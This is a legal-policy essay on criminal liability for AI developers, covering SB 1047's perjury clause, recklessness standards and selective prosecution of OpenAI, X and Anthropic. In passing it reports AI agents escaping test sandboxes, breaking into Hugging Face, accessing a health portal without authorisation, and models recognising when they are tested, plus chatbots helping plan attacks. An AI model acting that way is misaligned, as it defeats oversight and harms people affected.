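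A judge could narrow an AI offence in the same way, by limiting "unreasonable risk" to cases in which executives overruled their own safety staff or hid test results. Defendants would then have something close to the notice of wrongdoing that Buell's defence of open standards depends on. But a judge in the first AI case would have to make up that limit, without the decades of fraud cases that the justices in *Skilling* could draw on.

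Courts also narrow vague statutes late. Prosecutors had used the honest-services statute for 22 years before *Skilling* narrowed it. Skilling, whom nobody had accused of taking bribes, stayed in prison because an appeals court found that using the broader reading at his trial had not affected the verdict. Federal courts must generally accept state courts' reading of a state law, and in *Kolender* that reading was still too vague.

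### SB 1047 and its perjury clause

In 2024 California nearly attached a crime to standards of this kind. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and required them to report on their compliance. The only new criminal exposure came from the requirement, in the earlier drafts, to make some of those reports under penalty of perjury, which in California can mean up to four years in prison. The texts changed a good deal over five months:

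| Text | What the developer had to state | Safety standard | Penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Before training, why it believed the model would have no hazardous capability; without such a finding, annual compliance | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Perjury |
| July 3, 2024 | Each year, that it had complied, what critical harms the model could reasonably cause, and the risk that its safety protocol would fail | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Perjury |
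| As passed, August 2024 | Much the same information, unsworn | "Reasonable care" | No new crime |

The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required the most of developers. A company could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The company had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might later make to the model. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

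Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, objected that developers could not know such things before training, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. He wrote that a developer that got its prediction wrong might go to jail. The draft did not support that conclusion, because a company that made a good-faith error would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other safety requirements.

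By July legislators had dropped the safety determination. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required every covered developer to file a sworn certification, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers needed a safety protocol that would provide "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft's only definition of this phrase was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". California's loitering law had also used "reasonable assurance" and was still struck down, although there the phrase described a policeman's opinion rather than a company's written protocol.

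The July draft also prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause critical harm. An officer who swore that the company had complied was therefore also swearing that the risk was not unreasonable.

Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model would not count.

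The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave a more careful answer in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which its chief legal officer accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about the mental state. He objected that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise statements, such as the "magnitude" of harms a model might "reasonably" cause, and could face charges for leaving out a dire but unlikely consequence. He predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. He cited a study of financial disclosures which found that, beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

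In *California Senate Passes SB 1047* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball asked what lying to the government would mean when leading practitioners disagree about which safety practices are best. He noted that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would propose jury instructions that accounted for the "rigor and detail" of a developer's protocol, which he took to be for perjury trials. In the July text of the bill, the instructions were for cases about violations of its safety duties, and California's Judicial Council could reject them. Ball also pointed out that a legislative committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. Legislative analysts often list such costs when a bill expands a crime, even if they expect very few convictions.

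### Whether an honest mistake could be perjury

Wiener's reply refutes Y Combinator's claim. An executive who swears that a model is safe, and believes it, does not commit perjury even if the model later helps a terrorist.

His summary of the law was slightly too reassuring, though. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that you do not know to be true as equivalent to one you know to be false. Actually believing the statement is still a defence, even if you are mistaken. But an officer who signed an unqualified assurance about a model she knew nobody had properly tested could be criminally liable even if she did not know the assurance was false. She could protect herself by describing what the tests found and how uncertain the company was, which is also what a regulator should want.

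A harder case is an executive who certifies compliance when her experts disagree with each other. Suppose the head of safety emails her that the protocol does not provide reasonable assurance, two other experts tell her that it does, and she signs. A prosecutor with the email might argue that she knew the certification was false, but to convict her would have to prove that she did not believe the other two experts. The vague standard would help her at trial, because it is difficult to prove that someone lied about whether an assurance was "reasonable".

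It would help her much less during an investigation, because the email would be reason enough for a subpoena. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) defends Wiener's account of perjury and notes that prosecutors rarely charge it and even more rarely win a conviction. It also reports a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a developer. Requiring a knowing falsehood therefore addresses the fear that developers would be punished for honest mistakes, but not the fear that prosecutors would use the threat of a charge as leverage.

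The clause's main flaw was that it made officers swear to judgments as well as facts. An officer can state as fact whether the company ran a test and what it found, but whether the remaining risk is unreasonable is a judgment, and an oath doesn't make it any more precise.

### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener gave up the perjury clause in August. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, that the amended bill imposed "no new criminal liability". Developers would send the Attorney General unsworn statements of compliance, which would be subject to existing law on false documents. The amendments also abolished the planned Frontier Model Division and allowed civil penalties against developers for safety violations only if the violations caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.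 Brookings thought this limit on penalties weakened the bill far more than the loss of the perjury clause did.

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied in civil cases for centuries. The version that the California Legislature passed also listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No factor would have been conclusive. Together they would have given a jury a place to start, but the bill still didn't define how much risk was unacceptable.

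Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models because of their cost and size rather than the danger of their uses, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He said he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be "clear and enforceable". His reasons for the veto had little to do with vagueness and nothing to do with perjury. The bill contained no new crime by the time he acted, so the veto was not a victory over the criminalisation of AI research, as it is sometimes described. The following year, legislators added the good-faith exemption to SB 53 and cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly.

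### A model with a 1-in-1,000 risk

SB 1047 did not make it a crime to release a dangerous model. Suppose a legislature did so by punishing anyone who "recklessly deploys a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm", and defined catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A company estimates from its tests that its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to such a catastrophe in its first year. The head of safety asks for two more months to finish a filter that she expects to halve the risk. The chief executive refuses, because hospitals are waiting for the model and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The company releases the model with its existing safeguards and adds the filter when it is ready. Nothing bad happens, but someone leaks the estimate. Two honest prosecutors, Adams and Baker, consider whether to bring charges under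 the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness.

The chief executive read the estimate, so he knew about the risk, but Adams and Baker disagree about whether he "consciously disregards" it. Adams thinks he took it seriously, since he kept the existing safeguards and let work on the filter continue. Baker thinks he understood the risk and went ahead anyway, which is what disregarding a risk normally means. Baker has the better argument here. But if the safety team's estimates had ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, Adams and Baker would also have to settle which risk he was conscious of.

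The Code sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "substantial". Adams notes that a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 million, which is small compared with the model's likely benefits. Baker replies that a catastrophe could do far more harm than the statutory minimum. If it killed a million people, the same probability would mean 1,000 expected deaths.

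They could also disagree about which risk to measure. Adams points out that the company's early release added risk for only two months, which at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 6,000. Baker worries about what would happen if everyone behaved this way. If developers released 25 such models, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5%.

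**"Unjustifiable".** Adams points to the patients the model will help and the software flaws it will find. Baker says the executive can count only two months' worth of those benefits, because nearly all of them would still have arrived two months later. Adams answers that the competitor's model would have exposed the public to a similar risk in the meantime. Baker does not think one company's recklessness can justify another's.

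The Code refers to "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct" but does not specify how to weigh mixed motives. The executive wanted both to help hospitals and to beat a rival.

**"Gross deviation".** The last question is whether the executive departed grossly from what a law-abiding person would have done in his situation. Adams compares him with surgeons, who routinely perform operations with a risk of death above 1 in 1,000. Baker objects that patients consent to surgery and prefers a comparison with nuclear power. American regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the company's estimate. A jury could find either comparison sensible.

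Adams declines the case and Baker files charges. Both have followed the definition in good faith, so whether the executive is charged depends on which of them holds office. A third prosecutor who filed charges out of dislike for the company could copy Baker's reasons, and a judge would struggle to detect the motive.

The offence is also unclear because it requires recklessness about an "unreasonable risk", which means the executive must consciously disregard a risk that the release is unreasonably dangerous. A court would have to decide whether he needed to know only the facts that made the release dangerous, or also that other people would call the danger unreasonable.

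The offence would still be useful in clear cases. Adams and Baker would both bring charges if the estimate had been 1 in 5 and the executive had hidden it from the board, and neither would if it had been 1 in 10 million. Holmes would probably have said that every crime of degree works this way, and a court applying *Nash* and *Johnson* would probably uphold the statute. But the most important decisions about frontier models may fall between these extremes, where prosecutors disagree, while reckless drivers are usually easier to classify.

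The estimate is also much less reliable than it looks. A tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A company can run that many tests of whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody can release 3,000 comparable models and count how many cause a catastrophe. The estimate must therefore come largely from experts' judgment about how attackers would behave and which safeguards would hold, and equally competent experts might differ by a factor of 100.

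### What developers agree on

A jury can identify a "gross deviation" only if it knows what proper care requires. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz complained that there were no standard measures for assessing AI safety, and Brookings, which was much more supportive of SB 1047, agreed that discovering everything a frontier model could do was difficult.

Developers agree more about which procedures to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. The code includes commitments on testing and incident reporting. California's SB 53 now makes safety plans compulsory for the largest developers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, researchers at rival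 companies publicly criticised xAI. The episode shows that publishing such a report was a norm, but that a leading developer felt able to ignore it.

The science behind the tests is less settled, and testing has become harder in one respect because models can now sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour after release. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers that it thought it was being tested. Earlier that year the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold in its own policy. If a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold it set itself, a jury will find it difficult to conclude beyond reasonable doubt that another developer's model has crossed one.

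A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This is a good argument for regulating before the science is settled, but it does little to justify imprisoning people that early, because a regulator can correct a mistaken precaution more easily than a court can undo a prison sentence.

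Industry norms can also become looser. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every developer did this, a jury that compared them with one another would find no deviation. Civil courts can still hold a company liable in that situation. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them, because a whole industry may be careless. It seems fair to make a company pay damages on that basis, but imprisoning its executives for doing what every competitor did is much harder to defend.

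By late 2026, AI safety standards could support criminal charges for some procedural failures, such as releasing a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, or knowingly breaking a written promise not to release it. But a jury could not have used them to decide whether a developer should have withheld a carefully tested model with a 1-in-1,000 risk.

### A crime of filing false test results

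The legislature could instead punish anyone who "knowingly files a false report of a required safety test". Suppose the company had tested its model in a sandbox 3,000 times, its logs recorded three escapes, and the chief executive signed a report listing none. Adams and Baker would compare the report with the logs and find that it was false. They might still argue about whether the chief executive had read the logs, but witnesses and emails can settle that. Neither would have to judge how much risk society should accept.

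The certainty depends on what the report must contain. The number of tests and escapes is easy to check. If the form also asked the company to certify that the model was "acceptably safe", Adams and Baker would disagree again, this time about whether the executive had lied. Even a factual report leaves some room for dispute, because the company has to decide what counts as an escape and can mislead readers by choosing an easy test. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying the tests, but an exact list would leave the kind of gaps Buell warned about.

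The narrower offence also leaves out a great deal of harm. It would not cover a company that tested carelessly and honestly reported the wrong result, or one that ran only the tests the law required. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped during a test, before there was any result to misreport. The executive in the example could accurately report the 1-in-1,000 risk, release the model, and commit no crime under the new law even if thousands of people died.

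## Whether AI companies are singled out in practice

A company that claims selective prosecution has to point to similar companies that the prosecutor did not prosecute, because a biased prosecutor can give the same reasons as an honest one. An official who insults a company on television may well be biased, but the company still needs that comparison to show that the bias affected the decision to prosecute.

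### How much one case can prove

A fair comparison needs a second company whose conduct was about as serious, and which the same prosecutor knew about and could have charged. Even then, the prosecutor may have had a legitimate reason for choosing the first company, such as better evidence, a worse injury, or a plan to win one test case before bringing others. Courts hold defendants to a strict version of this comparison, and defendants rarely meet it.

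A single prosecution seldom proves much about whether a company was singled out. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that five developers had equally serious incidents and a state had the resources to prosecute only one. A prosecutor with a grudge against one of them would always choose it, while a fair prosecutor choosing at random would pick it 20% of the time. If we initially put the chance of a grudge against the developer charged at 10%, the charge should raise our estimate to about 36%. If the same prosecutor later chose freely among the five again and picked the same developer, the estimate would rise to about 74%.

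Now suppose this developer had by far the worst incident. A fair prosecutor would also have charged this developer, so the charge is no evidence of a grudge and the estimate stays at 10%.

Outsiders also can't fully compare how companies are treated, because prosecutors usually keep investigations secret. A rival that seems to have escaped scrutiny may have received a subpoena as well.

### Florida's pursuit of OpenAI

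On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The authorities say Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the shooting, had asked ChatGPT how many victims it takes to get into the media and when the student union would be busiest. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) reports that his last question was about the safety mechanism on his shotgun.

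A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He then moved against the company in several other ways:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April 21 | Uthmeier announces an investigation of OpenAI and subpoenas its records | Criminal |
| April | He adds the killings of two University of South Florida students, whose accused killer had also questioned ChatGPT | Criminal |
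| June 1 | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Civil |
| September 8 | Uthmeier proposes criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime | Legislative proposal |
| September | A federal judge sends the June lawsuit back to state court | Civil |
| September 28 | Florida asks the state court to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safeguards | Civil |
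| November 3 | Uthmeier wins a full term as attorney general | Election |

The subpoenas could have been broader. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors asked for about two years of policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and lists of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on three dates. The lists of names would worry employees most, because prosecutors could use them to decide whom to question.

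The criminal theory is that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have a conscious intent that the crime take place. Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find someone at OpenAI who wanted the shooting to happen, and nobody has suggested that anyone there did.

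OpenAI denied responsibility. A spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative.

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier would have a hard time establishing criminal liability. He also asked how far people want AI tools to watch them and guess whether they are planning a crime. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the case was "incredibly important" however it ended, because it drew attention to the dangers of these systems. They could both be right, but a criminal investigation that is unlikely to succeed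 is a burdensome way to draw attention to a danger, and much of the burden falls on the company under investigation.

Uthmeier seems to have recognised the gap in the law. He called the case "uncharted" territory, and in September he asked legislators to create a new crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the crime could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, but that his office published neither a full text nor the mental state prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier did say his office was asking how much executives knew about their chatbots' behaviour and how involved they were. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that the penalties he had in mind included fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and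 perhaps a suspension of business in the state.

A law like this would at least apply to OpenAI's competitors. It would also leave prosecutors to choose among many potential defendants, since criminals use every popular chatbot.

### Whether Florida ignored similar chatbots

OpenAI's rivals have built chatbots that are at least as likely to help someone plan a violent attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and posed as would-be attackers in 18 scenarios. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

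ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, but other chatbots did worse. Perplexity helped the supposed attackers in every response and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged them in 76% of its responses. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* mentions that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, wished one of them a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

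A fair prosecutor could reasonably have started with OpenAI, although Florida's focus on the company would look odd if test results were the only evidence. Uthmeier's prosecutors had chat logs from a man accused of killing two people in Florida, and later in April 2026 they learned that the suspect in another double killing had used the same chatbot. No researcher's test is comparable to that evidence. In Canada, OpenAI had also banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter without telling the police.

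This explanation has a weakness, because ChatGPT has more users than any rival chatbot. Even if all chatbots were equally dangerous, the next killer would be more likely to have used ChatGPT than any other. A prosecutor who investigates after a death, based on which chatbot the killer used, will therefore tend to investigate the company with the most users. This is a poor way to find the most careless company, though it isn't political bias.

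Uthmeier has also pursued technology companies that don't make general-purpose chatbots. In October 2025, six months before he investigated OpenAI, he sent criminal subpoenas to Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. He later filed a civil suit against the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform’s Safety*, 2025). He has also sued TikTok over what *AG James Uthmeier Launches Lawsuit Against TikTok for Deceiving Parents* (Florida Attorney General's Office) describes as deliberate efforts to attract minors. The June lawsuit against OpenAI follows the same pattern. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office), he accuses the company of hiding serious risks and marketing a dangerous product to children. These cases suggest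 hostility to large technology companies in general rather than to OpenAI in particular.

Other states have chosen other targets. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, for instance, Kentucky sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. That weakens any claim that Republican attorneys general have agreed to go after OpenAI, although it is not evidence about Uthmeier's own motives.

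His request in September to halt new models is harder to explain. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion relies heavily on AI agents misbehaving, including the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. These incidents have little to do with the Florida killings. The motion also cites an Axios report about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet he asks the court to restrain only OpenAI. The company replied that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

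Florida has a procedural answer because it filed the motion in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, and a court can't normally restrain a company that nobody has sued. The public evidence against OpenAI was also more detailed at the time, because Anthropic did not publish its account of Claude's actions on government websites until October 9, eleven days later. Florida also argued that OpenAI, which had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models, had asked for restraint itself.

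These points explain why Florida moved against OpenAI first, but not why it would leave Anthropic alone indefinitely, now that Anthropic has described similar behaviour in its own models. If Florida stops OpenAI's development over rogue agents and never asks Anthropic about them, OpenAI will have a much stronger claim that Uthmeier singled it out.

The election makes Uthmeier's motive harder to judge. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed him in 2025, so every step in the table before November 3 came while he was an unelected incumbent. Payne (2026), in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, calls him an "aggressive culture warrior" who used the office for attention-grabbing moves. A candidate seeking publicity gets more from investigating ChatGPT than from investigating Perplexity, which fewer voters have heard of.

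Party loyalty is a less convincing explanation, because Uthmeier is a Republican and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political group that supports President Trump.

In September 2026, Uthmeier's office still described the criminal investigation of OpenAI as ongoing, and by early December Florida had announced no charges. The investigation is separate from the civil suit, as Quartz (2026) noted, but anything an executive says in the civil case could help a prosecutor later, which gives OpenAI a reason to settle early. The state gains some leverage from the investigation even if it never leads to a charge.

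### Paris, X and Grok

Elon Musk, whose companies run the social network X and the chatbot Grok, says that French prosecutors are investigating him for political reasons. His case is easier to assess than OpenAI's because the same prosecutors have investigated several other platforms.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened its investigation in January 2025, after a member of parliament from President Macron's party complained that biased algorithms on X were probably distorting an automated data system, which can be a crime in France. Prosecutors later added allegations about Grok. It had written that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, and denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. It had also produced large numbers of sexual deepfakes of real people.

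In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office. Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, ignored a summons to voluntary interviews on April 20. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported in May that investigating judges had taken over the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a step similar to preliminary charges. The suspected offences now include complicity in distributing child pornography.

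Musk called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, before most of the allegations about Grok. X also said the case was political after the search, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026).

The prosecutors answered that the French constitution guarantees the independence of the judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). That describes the investigating judges better than the prosecutors, who work in a hierarchy under the justice minister. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that French prosecutors were not independent enough of the government to count as judicial officers, but since 2013 French law has forbidden the minister to give them instructions in individual cases. Because the judges are more independent, Musk's position is safer now that they decide whether to place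 him under formal investigation, although the prosecutors chose the case.

The unit's other cases are stronger evidence than the constitution. Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*, lists them:

- Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, faces preliminary charges over crimes that users allegedly committed on the app.
- The manager of Coco, a French chat site that closed in 2024, faces accusations that include complicity in spreading child pornography.
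- TikTok is under investigation over content that allegedly promotes suicide.

Johanna Brousse, who heads the unit, also ran the investigation that led to Durov's arrest at an airport near Paris in 2024. Musk has received only an invitation to an interview, which he ignored, so if anything she has treated him more gently so far.

Governments with little in common politically have objected to Grok's deepfakes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026. In November, Virginia and Oregon, whose attorneys general are both Democrats, sued SpaceX and X over the images, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026). Rival chatbot companies also make image generators, but none had caused a public scandal on this scale, so prosecutors who cared only about deepfakes would probably have chosen Grok.

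Musk's objection is more plausible when applied to the original investigation. Every large social network uses algorithms to decide what people see, and it is unusual to treat a biased algorithm as tampering with a data system. The investigation followed a complaint from a politician in the president's party, and Musk had been publicly supporting the far right in neighbouring Germany. None of this proves a political motive, but prosecutors would need to explain what X's algorithm did that other networks' algorithms did not.

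The US Justice Department has sided with Musk. In a letter obtained by the Wall Street Journal, it refused to help the French and accused them of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". It also argued that France was regulating a forum for free expression contrary to the First Amendment, according to an extract in Lawfare. The Paris office told Reuters it had no knowledge of the letter.

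That argument fits some of the allegations much better than others. The First Amendment protects Holocaust denial and would probably protect X's choices about what to show its users, but it does not protect child sexual abuse images, which are illegal in the United States too. In 2025 Congress also made it a crime to knowingly publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The department refused to help with any of the investigation, including the parts about conduct that American prosecutors could charge at home.

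Lawfare contrasts Musk, who has the backing of an American government that shares his outlook, with Durov, a French citizen who had no comparable protector. Musk may therefore be treated more favourably than others, at least in Washington.

The American phrase "regulating through prosecution" describes a real problem, though a different one from selectivity. The Paris prosecutors said that their ultimate aim was to make X comply with French law, and that the interviews would let executives describe the compliance measures they planned. Copland complained about this kind of leverage in American settlements. A prosecutor who uses it on every platform equally is still making rules that no legislature has passed.

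Ahead of her book's publication on September 2, Brousse also called for judges to place Musk under formal investigation, giving his lawyers a statement to quote. Her office had already made the same request officially. But a prosecutor who promotes a book about a suspect while judges are still considering his case makes it harder for the public to believe that she has no stake in the result.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

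The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, has demanded documents from two AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported on October 15 that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations and wanted records of safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The agency brings civil cases, so nobody risks prison directly, but it can choose its targets as freely as a prosecutor can.

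The politics of this choice are confusing. President Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, leaving only Republicans. He had also threatened criminal consequences for Anthropic, which was fighting his administration in court. But the commission treated OpenAI the same way as Anthropic, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. Critics would have had good grounds for suspicion if the commission had investigated Anthropic alone.

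The companies' own disclosures provide a simpler explanation. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic published its report on Claude's unintended actions six days before the news of the subpoenas. Anthropic's report cannot have prompted the inquiry, which the commission began during the summer and confirmed about two weeks before the subpoenas became public. But Axios had already described thousands of incidents at the two companies in September, and an agency that wanted to know about rogue models would naturally have asked both.

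An earlier inquiry also suggests that the commission chooses companies based on the subject it is investigating. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The seven included OpenAI, Meta, Snap, Character.AI and xAI, but not Anthropic, whose product, Claude, is used mainly for work. The change in subject can explain why Claude was left out then and is included now, without a political motive.

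The comparison should also include developers that have disclosed little. Google, Meta and xAI train advanced models too, and at least one of those models has probably worked around a restriction. An agency that starts from published incidents will mostly investigate the companies that publish them, so a developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and reports it will attract more subpoenas than one that doesn't look. This selection isn't politically motivated, but it gives companies the same reason to test less as a broad crime of recklessness would.

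### What larger studies have found

There are too few AI cases for statistics, so the best systematic evidence comes from other kinds of enforcement. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia measured American companies' long-term political connections by their campaign contributions and lobbying. Connected companies were less likely than unconnected ones to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and those that did paid lower penalties.

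Correia's more detailed results show that contributions worked better when they went to politicians who could put pressure on the agency, and that money spent on lobbyists who had once worked there did more than other lobbying. Companies with the money to lobby may also have better lawyers and accountants, but this is a less convincing explanation for their advantage because it would not explain why it mattered who received the money.

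Companies still choose their own political connections, so a study like Correia's cannot fully separate the effect of influence from other differences between companies that seek it and those that don't. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (2023), Amanda Heitz, Youan Wang and Zigan Wang addressed this problem by comparing companies that backed narrow winners of congressional elections with companies that backed narrow losers. Luck plays a large part in who wins a very close race, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The study found that political connections led to lighter environmental enforcement.

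Both studies concern civil agencies, and neither includes a frontier developer. They matter for AI because the leading developers have become large political donors to opposing sides. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz have financed Leading the Future, a group that opposes most state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards. If political connections affect enforcement against AI companies as they do elsewhere, a change of government could help one side and hurt the other.

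The most useful work on criminal cases is about politicians. In 2007 Donald Shields and John Cragan counted 375 elected officials and candidates whom federal prosecutors had investigated or indicted under President George W. Bush. Of these, 298 were Democrats and 67 were Republicans. The gap could reflect partisan targeting, but Shields and Cragan relied on cases that had become public, and Democrats may have held more of the offices that prosecutors were watching, such as those in big cities. The count also doesn't show how many guilty Republicans prosecutors ignored.

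Sanford Gordon's *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (2009) tests for bias without knowing that number. It assumes that a biased prosecutor will accept weaker cases against opponents than against allies. Suppose a Republican prosecutor charges Democrats who take bribes of $5,000 or more, but charges Republicans only if they take at least $50,000. The convicted Democrats will include many minor offenders, so on average they will get shorter sentences than the convicted Republicans. Lighter sentences for the other party are therefore a sign of bias against it, even though they can look like leniency.

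Gordon compared sentences in this way and found evidence of partisan bias in the Justice Department under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Other evidence led him to think the method might overstate the bias under Clinton and understate it under Bush.

The method assumes that sentences reflect how serious the cases were, so the comparison would be misleading if judges were harsher to one party's politicians. It also needs many convictions, so nobody could apply it to AI companies today. But Gordon's reasoning is useful even for a single case. A prosecutor who brings an unusually weak case against one company while declining stronger cases against others is behaving as a biased prosecutor would in Gordon's model. The weakness of Florida's accomplice theory is therefore relevant to selectivity, but it would be much better evidence of it if we knew of a stronger case that Uthmeier had turned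 down.

### Cases that officials drop or never bring

Critics of politicised enforcement usually worry that a government will target its enemies. A government can also protect its friends, and Correia's results suggest that this happens. Favouritism is harder to detect because a company that escapes enforcement has no reason to complain.

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *Deleting Tech Enforcement* (2025) that federal agencies under the Trump administration had dropped or halted enforcement against 165 companies in about six months. About a quarter were technology companies. The group connected this to the technology industry's political spending, which it put at $1.2 billion during and since the 2024 election campaign.

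The one-quarter figure shows that technology companies did better than others only if they made up less than a quarter of the companies facing enforcement when Trump took office. New administrations also drop some of their predecessors' cases for policy reasons, and the count combines civil and criminal matters. A better test would compare how often donors and non-donors escaped enforcement in similar cases.

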